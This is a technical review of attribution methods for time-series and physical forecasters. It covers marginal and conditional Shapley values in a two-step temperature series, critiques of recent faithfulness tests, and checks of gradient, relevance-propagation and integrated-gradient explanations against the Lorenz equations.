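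Longer lead times would help for the same reason. *Realtime forecasting of solar energetic particle event and proton flux* (2026) uses permutation importance to rank a wider range of measurements for forecasts 24 hours ahead. Magnetic properties of the Sun's active regions rank first, though 10 MeV flux and X-rays still contribute appreciably. The 10 MeV channel may therefore almost completely dominate Ji and colleagues' map largely because of the short lags and the lack of competing inputs.

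Changing the label while keeping the inputs the same would be the cleanest way to test whether the map reflects physics or labelling. Rotti and colleagues mention a second operational threshold, 1 pfu in the 100 MeV channel, which matters for astronauts outside their spacecraft. One could retrain the same forest to forecast crossings of that threshold and redraw the map. If the 10 MeV channel still dominates, low-energy protons probably do carry an early signal. If the 100 MeV channel dominates instead, the original map reflected the definition of an event.

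## A two-step series: how correlation in time distorts importance scores

The nested proton channels carry overlapping information, which may be why one of them received nearly all the importance. Successive readings from a single instrument also share information. Today's temperature is usually close to yesterday's, so a high score for yesterday's reading could mean that the forecaster uses it, or only that it resembles a reading the forecaster uses. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that existing attribution methods can't reliably distinguish these cases. Its test case is a series of only two readings, so the scores can be calculated by hand. Doing so confirms some of the paper's results and contradicts others.

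### Three forecasters and two conditions

Let x₁ be yesterday's temperature and x₂ today's, both measured as departures from their long-term average, so that each has a mean of zero. Today's temperature is a multiple of yesterday's plus random noise:

x₂ = δx₁ + ε

Two forecasters predict tomorrow's temperature:

f₁ = βx₂

f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

Yesterday's temperature affects f₁ only through today's temperature. It affects f₂ both through today's temperature and directly, through the term γx₁.

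The paper then removes the noise, so that x₂ = δx₁ exactly, and compares f₁ with a third forecaster:

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The bracket is zero for every pair of temperatures that can occur, so f₁ and f₃ give the same forecasts on all real data and differ only on off-manifold inputs.

According to the paper, an importance score should meet two conditions. First, it should depend only on the forecaster's output for inputs that can occur, so two forecasters that agree on all such inputs must get the same scores. Second, an input should score zero if it adds no information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known. The paper draws these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each input that does add information, and calls an explanation faithful if its scores imply the same graph. By this standard, x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃, and more than zero under f₂.

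The paper tested eight common methods. KernelSHAP is the standard way of approximating Shapley values, TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt it to sequences, and TS-MULE is a version of LIME for time series. The other four use gradients. Two of these are Saliency, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each input, and SmoothGrad, which averages that sensitivity over noisy copies of the input. The table gives each method's average score for x₁.

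| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

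KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods are right about f₁ and f₂ and fail only on f₃. So six of the eight methods separate direct from mediated influence in the noisy series, although the abstract says existing methods conflate them. TS-MULE fails on f₁ by 0.01. ShapTime fails by a wide margin, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Most software fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, which gives marginal Shapley values. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with the known ones. If yesterday was very hot, the marginal version can use any recorded temperature for today's value, while the conditional version uses mostly hot ones. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with marginal ones,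 which are much simpler to estimate.

With two inputs, the Shapley value of x₁ is the average of two steps, one for each order:

φ₁ = ½[v(x₁) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₂)]

Take the marginal version for f₃, which multiplies out to (β + γ)x₂ − γδx₁. With nothing known, the expected forecast is 0. Learning x₁ moves it to −γδx₁, because the values filled in for x₂ average zero. Learning x₁ after x₂ also moves the forecast by −γδx₁. Both steps are the same, so

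φ₁ = −γδx₁

For any linear forecaster, the marginal score is the input's coefficient times its departure from the mean (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). The score of x₁ is 0 under f₁ and γx₁ under f₂. If γ and δ are both 0.5 and x₁ follows a standard bell curve, whose average absolute value is 0.80, the average absolute scores are 0.40 under f₂ and 0.20 under f₃. The paper's KernelSHAP figures, 0.42 and 0.20, fit these values.

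Now take the conditional version for f₁. Learning x₁ first changes the expected value of x₂ from 0 to δx₁, and so moves the expected forecast from 0 to βδx₁. Learning x₁ after x₂ changes nothing, so

φ₁ = ½βδx₁

x₁ receives half of the mediated influence, although f₁ does not use x₁. For f₃ in the noiseless series, the score is again βδx₁/2, because the conditional version fills in only pairs that can occur in that series.

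Each version therefore breaks a different condition. The conditional version treats f₁ and f₃ alike, as the first condition requires, but credits an input that f₁ doesn't use, which breaks the second. The marginal version gives that input no credit but treats f₁ and f₃ differently, which breaks the first. (Its score for f₃ also breaks the second condition, but this happens only when the dependence is exact.)

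Only the conditional version of SHAP gives x₁ a nonzero score under f₁, as the derivation and KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 show, contrary to the paper's theorem that both versions do. The proof in the appendix concerns a different quantity, the average distance the expected forecast moves when x₁ alone becomes known. That movement is the first of the two steps in the conditional Shapley value. Its average size is the same under f₁ and f₂ when γ = −2βδ, so it doesn't always distinguish the two forecasters. Their marginal scores in that case are 0 and −2βδx₁, which are easy to tell apart. The confusion may come from the word "marginal", which the paper uses for conditioning on one input alone.

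### Is the score for f₃ a mistake?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a program's inputs from the real-world quantities they record. One can enter any numbers into a forecasting program, regardless of the actual weather, and see what it returns. On this view, −γδx₁ is correct because f₃ contains x₁ with the coefficient −γδ.

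This matters when a sensor fails. Suppose β = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.5, and that yesterday was 2 degrees warmer than average and today is 1 degree warmer. Both forecasters predict that tomorrow will be 1 degree above average. If a faulty thermometer reads 1.2 degrees above average today, f₁ predicts 1.2 and f₃ predicts 2.2. The marginal scores reveal this difference, but scores from any method that meets the first condition cannot.

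The case against the marginal score is that it depends on γ, which the training data don't determine. Every value of γ fits the data equally well, so the value a network learns depends on arbitrary factors such as its starting weights. Two scientists could train on the same record, get γ = 5 and γ = −5, and report opposite signs for the effect of yesterday's temperature. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved more generally that marginal explanations can be unstable or even undefined if one compares forecasters only by their outputs on real data.

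So the score for f₃ is accurate about the program but gives no information about the weather. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and they tested this. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they chose the inputs by marginal scores, because those scores identify the inputs that the model uses. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores identified more of the 40, because the fitted model had dropped some genes that were correlated with ones it kept.

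Conditional scores don't reveal mechanisms, though, because any input correlated with a useful one also gets credit. Higgs and colleagues warn that a forecaster rebuilt from its highest-scoring inputs can keep its skill without having the right mechanism, particularly when the omitted inputs are correlated with the retained ones.

Whether a mediated influence should score zero is also debatable. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) had already worked out the f₁ case in *Causal Shapley Values*, with the same result. They split each score into a direct and an indirect part, and marginal values contain only the direct part. In their example, a model forecasts bicycle rentals using temperature but not season. The marginal explanations are identical for two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter, although 13°C is cool for the autumn day and warm for the winter one.

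Heskes and colleagues also describe a version that credits a root cause with all of its indirect effect. Under f₁, x₁ would get βδx₁ and x₂ would get β(x₂ − δx₁), which is β times the part of today's temperature that can't be predicted from yesterday's. That seems a sensible way to explain a physical process in which earlier states produce later ones, but it violates the 2026 paper's second condition.

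### When yesterday fixes today

In the noiseless series, neither input adds anything to the forecast once the other is known. Applied strictly, the paper's definition therefore removes the arrows to the forecast from both x₁ and x₂, although the paper's diagram keeps the one from x₂. The definition then implies that f₁ = βx₂ depends on neither input. Shapley values and integrated gradients must break the second condition however they score x₁, because their scores have to add up to βx₂ and so can't both be zero.

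The conclusion about f₃ also holds only when one input depends exactly on the other. With any noise, even a random error of a thousandth of a degree, f₁ and f₃ differ on real data, and f₃ is a case of f₂ with different coefficients. The arrow from x₁ then returns, and the nonzero score that counted as an error becomes correct. Measurements of nature always contain some noise, so exact dependence arises mainly when one input is calculated from another.

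One way to satisfy both conditions is to redraw an input from the values consistent with all the other inputs and measure how far the forecast moves. The resulting score for x₁ is zero under f₁ and f₃ and nonzero under f₂. The paper recommends building on this idea, but in a strongly correlated series every reading gets a low score, even one that the forecast depends on entirely. Suppose δ = 1 and the noise is a tenth as large as the usual variation in x₁. Under f₁, which uses only today's temperature, the score of x₂ would average only 0.08β, while the forecast typically departs from its mean by 0.80β.

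The formal definition of the graph has another problem when a forecaster has several outputs, because it also treats the other forecasts as known. Suppose forecasts for two cities both rise with x₁. One can work out x₁ from one city's forecast and the remaining inputs, so x₁ adds no information about the other city's forecast. The definition therefore deletes the arrows from x₁ to both forecasts, although an illustration in the paper shows arrows from one input to two forecasts. The second condition, as worded for scores, avoids the problem because it leaves out the other forecasts.

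### Averaging does not help

Averaging over a dataset doesn't remove these faults, because they are present in nearly every window. The 0.20 for KernelSHAP under f₃ is already an average of absolute scores. Under f₁, the absolute conditional scores for x₁ average |βδ|/2 times the average size of x₁, regardless of the number of windows. Signed scores would average to zero, but so would the correct score γx₁ under f₂. The paper's proposed global explanation, a table of influences by source variable, target variable and lag, averages the local entries before taking absolute values. If those entries have signs, the true influence of x₁ in f₂ will average to zero.

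Averaging can also miss a real dependence. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two inputs whose real data all lie on a ring. The function depends on the first input, but that input's marginal SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring because they chose the function's values off the ring to cancel the effects on the ring. A trained forecaster is unlikely to produce such exact cancellation, but the example proves that a model can depend on an input whose average SHAP value is low.

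Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. They proved that an input with a small average absolute score on the shuffled data is safe to discard. Shuffling creates many more impossible combinations, so this guarantee comes from deliberately violating the 2026 paper's first condition. The test can also keep inputs that could be discarded. It would give x₁ a substantial score under f₃, although in the noiseless series one can drop either x₁ or x₂ without loss if one keeps the other.

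### Plausible replacements: FIT, WinIT and Dynamask

Some newer methods try to replace readings with plausible values. The 2026 paper describes three of them, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, as the most promising starting point. FIT and WinIT gave x₁ a score of 0.00 under all three forecasters, so they missed the direct influence in f₂. Dynamask scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.00, which the paper counts as correct for all three. This is weak evidence, since a method that always returned zero would have done as well as FIT and WinIT, and Dynamask's result depends on counting 0.01 as a direct influence. The same score made TS-MULE fail on f₁.

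*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduces FIT, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when new readings arrive, and how much of that change one reading accounts for when a second network fills in the others. However, FIT scores each reading only for the prediction made at the same time step, so it doesn't count a temperature's effect on a prediction made a day later.

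Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT to capture such delays. To score x₁, WinIT removes x₁ and all later readings of that variable, replaces them with values generated from earlier ones, and measures the change in the prediction. It then subtracts the change from removing only the later readings. The team tested the methods on simulated data in which a spike changes the outcome some steps later. On a scale where 1 is perfect, WinIT scored 0.996, Dynamask 0.502 and FIT 0.002.

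WinIT should still assign importance to x₁ under f₁, because its replacements depend only on the past. Removing both readings changes the forecast by |βx₂|, and removing only x₂ changes it by |βε|. With δ = 0.5, β = 1 and standard normal distributions for x₁ and the noise, the difference averages about 0.09. This average is the same for f₁ and f₂ when γ = −2βδ, so the argument in the paper's appendix applies better to WinIT than to KernelSHAP. The reported zeros may instead come from how the paper adapted FIT and WinIT, which compare probabilities, to forecasters that return a single number.

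Dynamask, introduced in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021), replaces readings without using a generator. It gives every reading a weight between 0 and 1 and blends the reading with a moving average of its neighbours. A weight of 1 keeps the reading, and a weight of 0 replaces it entirely. The method adjusts the weights to keep the forecast close to the original, with a penalty that pushes a chosen share of them towards 1 and the rest towards 0. If that share is half, only one of two readings can have a weight near 1, and under f₂ the less influential one will score near zero even though the forecaster uses it. Blending can also produce unrealistic values. In the noiseless series with δ = 0.5, replacing x₁ in the pair (2, 1) with the average of the two gives (1.5, 1), which never occurs.

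Newer methods don't always do better than older ones. *TIMING* (2025) found that integrated gradients performed very well compared with recent time-series methods when positive and negative scores could no longer cancel in the test.

### Scoring readings in groups

Another approach is to give correlated inputs a single shared score. Miroshnikov and colleagues showed that marginal and conditional scores for whole groups are the same if the groups are independent of each other. With x₁ and x₂ in one group, the score under both f₁ and f₃ is βx₂, the entire forecast. This removes the disagreement, along with any information about which day mattered.

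Independent groups are hard to find in a long series because each reading resembles the next and there is no natural place to divide them. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* examined the same problem in gridded weather data, using FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog. The explanations depended heavily on how the inputs were grouped, and relying on one grouping gave misleading results. The paper recommends comparing several groupings, since each helps answer a different question about the model. For a time series, one could compare hourly, daily and weekly blocks.

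### Training a forecaster to work with missing inputs

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHAPformer, which needs no replacement values. SHAPformer is a transformer, a network that weighs its inputs with a mechanism called attention, and it hides an input by setting that input's attention weight to zero. During training, each past day and each additional variable has a 50% chance of being hidden, so the network learns to forecast from the remaining inputs. To explain a forecast, SHAPformer runs on every combination of input groups and puts the results directly into the Shapley formula.

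Hertel and colleagues tested it on artificial electricity demand, for which they could calculate reference explanations from the rules that generated the data. All but one of the comparison methods explained an ordinary transformer. The exception was the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a separate network that produces its own importance scores.

| Method | Error in global importance (percentage points) | Error in local explanations |
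|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 |
| WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.049 |
| PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.056 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 8.04 | not applicable |
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.063 |

SHAPformer's forecasts were almost as accurate as the ordinary transformer's, with a typical error of 0.060 against 0.059, but it took nearly twelve times as long to train. It also underestimated the effect of the month. The number of combinations doubles with every added group, so the method suits a dozen or so groups better than hundreds of separate readings.

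The comparison somewhat favours SHAPformer. The reference explanations are SHAP values that account for the dependencies between inputs, much as conditional values do. They describe the process that generated the data, but the ordinary transformer may have learned to use the inputs differently. As Hertel and colleagues acknowledge, an accurate explanation of that transformer would then count as an error.

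They argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data, and the two-step series suggests how that is possible. A network trained with x₂ hidden half of the time would learn to predict βδx₁ from x₁ alone. Its Shapley value for x₁ would be βδx₁/2, the same as the conditional score under f₁, but here the score is justified because the network does use x₁ when x₂ is missing. However, this network is no longer f₁, so SHAPformer can't explain a forecaster already trained in the usual way.

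On real demand data from a German grid operator, SHAPformer and the ordinary transformer had nearly equal errors of 266 and 263 megawatts. SHAPformer's explanations ranked the previous week's demand first. PermutationSHAP, applied to the ordinary transformer, gave past demand much less importance and emphasised the hour and day of the week. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the two networks learned different dependencies, but the two explanation methods also treat correlated inputs differently. Running PermutationSHAP on SHAPformer would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

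## The Lorenz equations: checking explanations against known physics

Hertel and colleagues could score explanations of electricity demand because they had written the rules that generated it. Higgs and colleagues took their rules from physics. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations for a simplified fluid heated from below, and calculated from the equations what each kind of explanation should look like. They found that the common explanation methods measure three different things, which is easy to confirm by hand. They also found that explanations tended to match the physics worst in the states where the network forecast best. This second result is harder to interpret because it may come partly from how they scored agreement.

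### The system and the network

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the equations in 1963:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is proportional to the speed at which the fluid overturns, y to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z to the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. The state (x, y, z) never settles or repeats. It traces a butterfly shape, called the attractor, circling one lobe for a while and then crossing to the other. States that start close together on a lobe stay close for some time, but in the region between the lobes a tiny difference can determine which lobe the state circles next.

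The network takes the current state and forecasts the state 0.25 time units later. This is roughly two-fifths of a circuit near the middle of a lobe, which lasts about 0.62 time units. The network has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU units, each of which passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. Higgs and colleagues simulated 2,000 time units, trained the network on the first 64% and tested it on the last 20%. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data (R² = 0.9999).

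### Sensitivities from the equations

The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each rate of change responds to each variable, and it follows directly from the equations. At the centre of the right-hand lobe, (8.49, 8.49, 27), all three rates are zero, and the Jacobian is:

| | Sensitivity to x | Sensitivity to y | Sensitivity to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| dy/dt | 28 − z = 1 | −1 | −x = −8.49 |
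| dz/dt | y = 8.49 | x = 8.49 | −8/3 = −2.67 |

These are instantaneous sensitivities, whereas the network forecasts 0.25 time units ahead. A tangent-linear model bridges the gap by applying the Jacobian at every short step along the path. At the lobe centre the state doesn't move, so the same Jacobian J applies throughout and the answer is the matrix exponential e^(0.25J):

| | Sensitivity to x now | Sensitivity to y now | Sensitivity to z now |
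|---|---|---|---|
| x after 0.25 | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| y after 0.25 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −0.29 |
| z after 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.77 | −0.78 |

At first z has no effect on x, but after a quarter of a time unit it has the largest effect on x of the three variables, because z changes y, which changes x. Three of the other eight entries have opposite signs in the two tables.

In the corridor the sensitivities are much larger. At (0, 0, 15), raising y by 0.1 increases y by about 0.56 and x by about 0.29 a quarter of a time unit later. At the lobe centre, the same change alters no variable by more than 0.08. Higgs and colleagues found this pattern in the network's gradients, which were weak on the lobes and peaked in the corridor, where y mattered most, x came next and z mattered little.

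A fair reference for the network has to cover the full 0.25 time units, but Higgs and colleagues don't specify whether theirs does. The two tables above have a cosine similarity of only 0.40, where 1 means the tables are in exact proportion and 0 means they are unrelated. A perfect forecaster would therefore score badly against the instantaneous Jacobian.

*Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh, 2026) measured how quickly the two kinds of sensitivity diverge as the time step grows. It compared a trained network's error in the instantaneous Jacobian, scaled by the length of the step, with its error in the Jacobian over the whole step. For a step of 0.001, the ratio of the squared errors was 1.02, so either could be used in place of the other. For a step of 0.1, it was 0.002. The high scores that Higgs and colleagues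 report suggest that they used the Jacobian over the whole step.

### Input-times-gradient and relevance propagation

Input-times-gradient multiplies each sensitivity by the value of the input:

Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model with no constant term, these scores are exactly what each input contributes to the output. For other models, their sum approximates the difference between the forecast and the network's output when every input is zero. The method approximates integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, using the gradient at the actual input instead of the average gradient along the path from the baseline to that input.

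Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts with the forecast and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until all of it has reached the inputs. Each unit hands its share, or relevance, to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σ over k of [ aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σ over j of aⱼwⱼₖ) ] × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the output of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance already assigned to unit k. The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero.

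Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4 and received contributions of +6 and −2. If ε is negligible, it passes back +6 and −2. The α1β0 rule instead counts only positive contributions, so the unit passes the whole 4 to the unit that contributed +6. The γ rule is a compromise that enlarges positive weights. With γ = 0.5, the contributions become 9 and −2, and the unit passes back about 5.1 and −1.1.

In a ReLU network, the plain rule without ε gives the same scores as input-times-gradient, so it has the same implicit baseline of zero. The α1β0 rule suits classification, where the aim is often to find evidence for a label. It is a poor choice for most physical forecasts because fluids and weather depend on a balance between opposing effects, such as heating and cooling, and the rule ignores one side of that balance.

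### A reference for each family

Higgs and colleagues built a reference for each family of methods by taking its formula and replacing the network's gradients with derivatives from the Lorenz equations. The tangent-linear reference is the plain derivative. The state-weighted reference multiplies the derivative by the state, as input-times-gradient does. The path-integrated reference uses the formula for integrated gradients.

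The rate dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z is simple enough to work out all three by hand. These are the scores at the lobe centre:

| Reference | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear | 8.49 | 8.49 | −2.67 | no meaning |
| State-weighted | 72 | 72 | −72 | 72 |
| Path-integrated from (0, 0, 0) | 36 | 36 | −72 | 0 |
| Path-integrated from the mean state, about (0, 0, 23.5) | 36 | 36 | −9.3 | 62.7 |

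Every row comes from the same exact equation, without a network. Yet z ranks last in importance in the first row, ties with the other variables in the second, ranks first in the third and ranks last again in the fourth. The first row is a sensitivity and the last two are attributions from different baselines, so they measure different things.

The state-weighted row is harder to defend. The rate is zero both at the lobe centre and at the origin, so scores that explain the difference should add up to zero, but these add up to 72 because the formula counts the product xy twice, once for x and once for y. Input-times-gradient has the same fault, so a network with perfect derivatives would match the state-weighted reference exactly, double counting included. A high score against that reference is therefore evidence that the network's derivatives are right, but not that input-times-gradient divides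 a forecast sensibly among the inputs.

Higgs and colleagues call each reference a ground truth only for its own family, and they note that the state-weighted and path-integrated versions are new constructions rather than established physical quantities.

### Three groups of methods

The team applied seven methods to 500 states and, for each method and state, recorded a score for each of the nine input-output pairs. They correlated the methods' scores with each other and with the references. The plain gradient grouped with the tangent-linear reference. Input-times-gradient and the three propagation rules grouped with the state-weighted reference. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values grouped with the path-integrated reference.

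The table gives two of the four measures of agreement. Sign agreement is the share of scores with the same sign as the reference, leaving out the weakest quarter. Magnitude correlation compares the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs.

| Measure | Against the matching reference | Against a mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86–0.99, leaving out the α1β0 rule | 0.19–0.33 |

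Guessing would give a sign agreement of about 0.5, so the mismatched scores are only moderately better than chance. Higgs and colleagues explain these scores by saying that the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each Jacobian entry, which all three references share. That can't be the full explanation, because weighting an entry by the state can reverse its sign. The sensitivity of dx/dt to x is −10 everywhere, but the state-weighted score is −85 at the centre of the right-hand lobe and +85 at the centre of the left-hand lobe, where x is negative. The two attribution references probably agree as often as they do because x and y average close to zero, so their departures from the origin and from the mean state nearly always have the same sign. The references conflict mainly over z.

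Higgs and colleagues used the α1β0 rule in only one layer, with the ε rule in the rest, but this lowered the correlation with input-times-gradient to 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the ε and γ rules. A report of relevance scores is therefore incomplete if it doesn't name the rule used in each layer, since that choice can change the result.

The choice of baseline mattered at least as much. With the mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients assigned about equal importance to the two lobes. When Higgs and colleagues moved the baseline to the far edge of the left-hand lobe, importance fell to nearly zero close to that point and grew towards the right-hand lobe. They also computed Shapley values by filling in unknown inputs from real states near the one being explained. The map looked much like the plain gradient, as expected, since both describe small departures from the current state.

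Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score. In the dz/dt example, z has a negative score when measured from the origin, but a positive one when measured from the mean state if z is below 23.5. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment by Sturmfels and colleagues in which integrated gradients gave most inputs different signs with a zero baseline than with a mean baseline.

### Earlier tests with known answers

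Climate scientists had already tested explanations against known answers, using an invented function instead of a physical system. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each. They applied a separate piecewise linear function to the value at each grid point and summed the results to get the output, so the correct attribution for each map was known exactly. A network trained on the data explained 99% of the variance.

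Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and the plain propagation rule each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The plain gradient had a correlation of almost zero, but it measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so this isn't really a failure. The α1β0 rule gave every grid point the same sign as the forecast. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output, although the Atlantic had lowered it.

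For a sum of separate functions, integrated gradients with a zero baseline recover each contribution exactly, so nearly all of the gap between 0.8 and 1 must come from the network. Mamalakis and colleagues accordingly warn that the network only approximates the function. It explained 99% of the variance but had not learned quite the right contributions. Neighbouring grid points have similar temperatures, so the network can probably assign part of one point's contribution to another with little effect on its forecasts.

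In a companion study, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network on simulated maps of annual temperature. From a map for one year, the network estimated the global mean temperature with natural variability removed. For 2022 it gave 15.4°C, and the team explained that one number from several baselines:

| Baseline | Network's output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
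|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs zero | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Mid-latitude land and ocean, including the Himalayas |
| The simulated year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |

Attributions computed with the zero baseline show only that the network can distinguish the planet from a freezing one. Those computed with the 1850–1880 baseline relate to global warming, which is closer to what a climate scientist would want to know. The simulated year 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, yet that region received little attribution. The team interprets this as a sign that the network had learned to ignore natural variability. Integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline.

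Methods with a built-in zero baseline also give every input whose value is zero a score of zero, even when that value matters. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) call this weakness "ignorance to zero input" in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. In a river forecast where zero means no rain, such a method could never attribute a drought to the lack of rain.

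### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

The benchmark function was a plain sum, so it had no interactions between inputs and no chaos. The Lorenz system has both, and it also lets one compare the quality of explanations in different states.

For each state, Higgs and colleagues measured an explanation's error as one minus its cosine similarity to the reference. They compared this error with how unevenly the local dynamics stretch small differences, measured as the ratio of the strongest stretching in any direction to the weakest. Over 0.25 time units, this ratio is about 38 at the lobe centre and about 1,000 at the point (0, 0, 15) in the corridor. For six of the seven methods, the error against the matching reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The forecast error rose weakly with the ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.23. These explanations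 were therefore worst on the lobes, where the forecasts tended to be best.

Higgs and colleagues argue that small errors hardly grow on a lobe, so many different sets of wrong sensitivities can produce good forecasts there. Any forecaster would make larger errors in the corridor, because the system itself amplifies them. Higgs and colleagues take the closer match with the true Jacobian in the corridor as a sign that the network has learned the local dynamics.

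The shape of the attractor probably contributes too. Each lobe is almost a flat sheet, so the training data contain very few pairs of states that differ only in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. The data therefore barely constrain how the forecast should respond to such a difference, and the network's derivative in that direction could be almost anything. The noiseless two-step temperature series had the same problem, since every value of γ fitted the data equally well.

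The results in Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy's *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) fit this account. Their Lorenz network had an average error below 5% in the rates of change, but over a long run it followed a path that the real system almost never takes, and its long-run statistics were wrong. They also checked its Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small differences grow or shrink. The network roughly matched the true growth rate of about 0.9 but not the true contraction rate of about −14.5. Contraction pulls states onto the attractor, so it acts in the direction where the data have almost no spread. When they trained a similar network on the true Jacobian as well, the combined error in the exponents fell from 9.7 to 0.012.

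Higgs and colleagues score agreement by cosine similarity, which may exaggerate the difference between the lobes and the corridor because it is a relative measure. Suppose the network's estimate of how z affects later z is too high by 1, and all its other sensitivities are perfect. This error would lower the similarity from 1 to 0.75 at the lobe centre, but only to 0.99 at (0, 0, 15), where the other sensitivities are much larger. Explanations on the lobes could therefore score worse even if the network's derivatives were no less accurate there in absolute terms. Plotting the absolute errors as well would show whether this is the case.

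Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, also found a gap between skill and learned dynamics, but with a different pattern across the attractor. They trained networks on Lorenz data with 10% noise. Standard training gave fairly accurate rates of change over most of the attractor but badly wrong Jacobians. The rates were least accurate near the origin, where the state switches lobes. These networks learned rates of change from noisy data rather than forecasts from clean data, so the results don't contradict those of Higgs and colleagues. But they do suggest that networks don't always learn the dynamics best in the corridor.

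Ko and colleagues also offer a remedy that doesn't require the equations. They find groups of nearby states in the data, follow how each group spreads out, and train the network to reproduce the spreading. This greatly improved the Jacobians. Kang and colleagues, who assume access to a physical model, match the Jacobian both at the training states and at randomly shifted states nearby, because a network can have the right sensitivities at the training points and the wrong ones between them.

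Chaos also complicates a common test of explanations, which checks that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the scores. Higgs and colleagues point out that this may be the wrong standard for systems in which small changes have large effects. An explanation that changed sharply in the corridor could be correct.

### What a global map loses

Because the system has only three variables, Higgs and colleagues can show local scores for thousands of states at once by colouring each point of the attractor. This gives a global explanation without averaging over time, so the corridor and the lobes remain visible. No such picture is possible for the Beijing forecaster, which has 264 inputs, and an analyst would have to average the scores.

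Which effects cancel out in a signed average depends on the method. The Lorenz equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so every state on one lobe has a mirror image on the other, and over a long run the system visits both equally often. The two lobe centres are such a pair:

| Score for x | Right-hand lobe | Left-hand lobe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of dx/dt | −10 | −10 | −10 |
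| State-weighted score for dx/dt | −85 | 85 | 0 |
| Sensitivity of dz/dt | 8.49 | −8.49 | 0 |
| State-weighted score for dz/dt | 72 | 72 | 72 |

On average, the sensitivities suggest that x affects itself but not z, while the state-weighted scores suggest that x affects z but not itself. Averaging absolute values would hide which effects change sign between the lobes. The signs also best distinguished the families of methods. Correlations between signed scores from the plain gradient and those from methods with a built-in baseline ranged from −0.08 to 0.02. Without the signs, the correlations reached 0.35, making the methods look more similar than they were.

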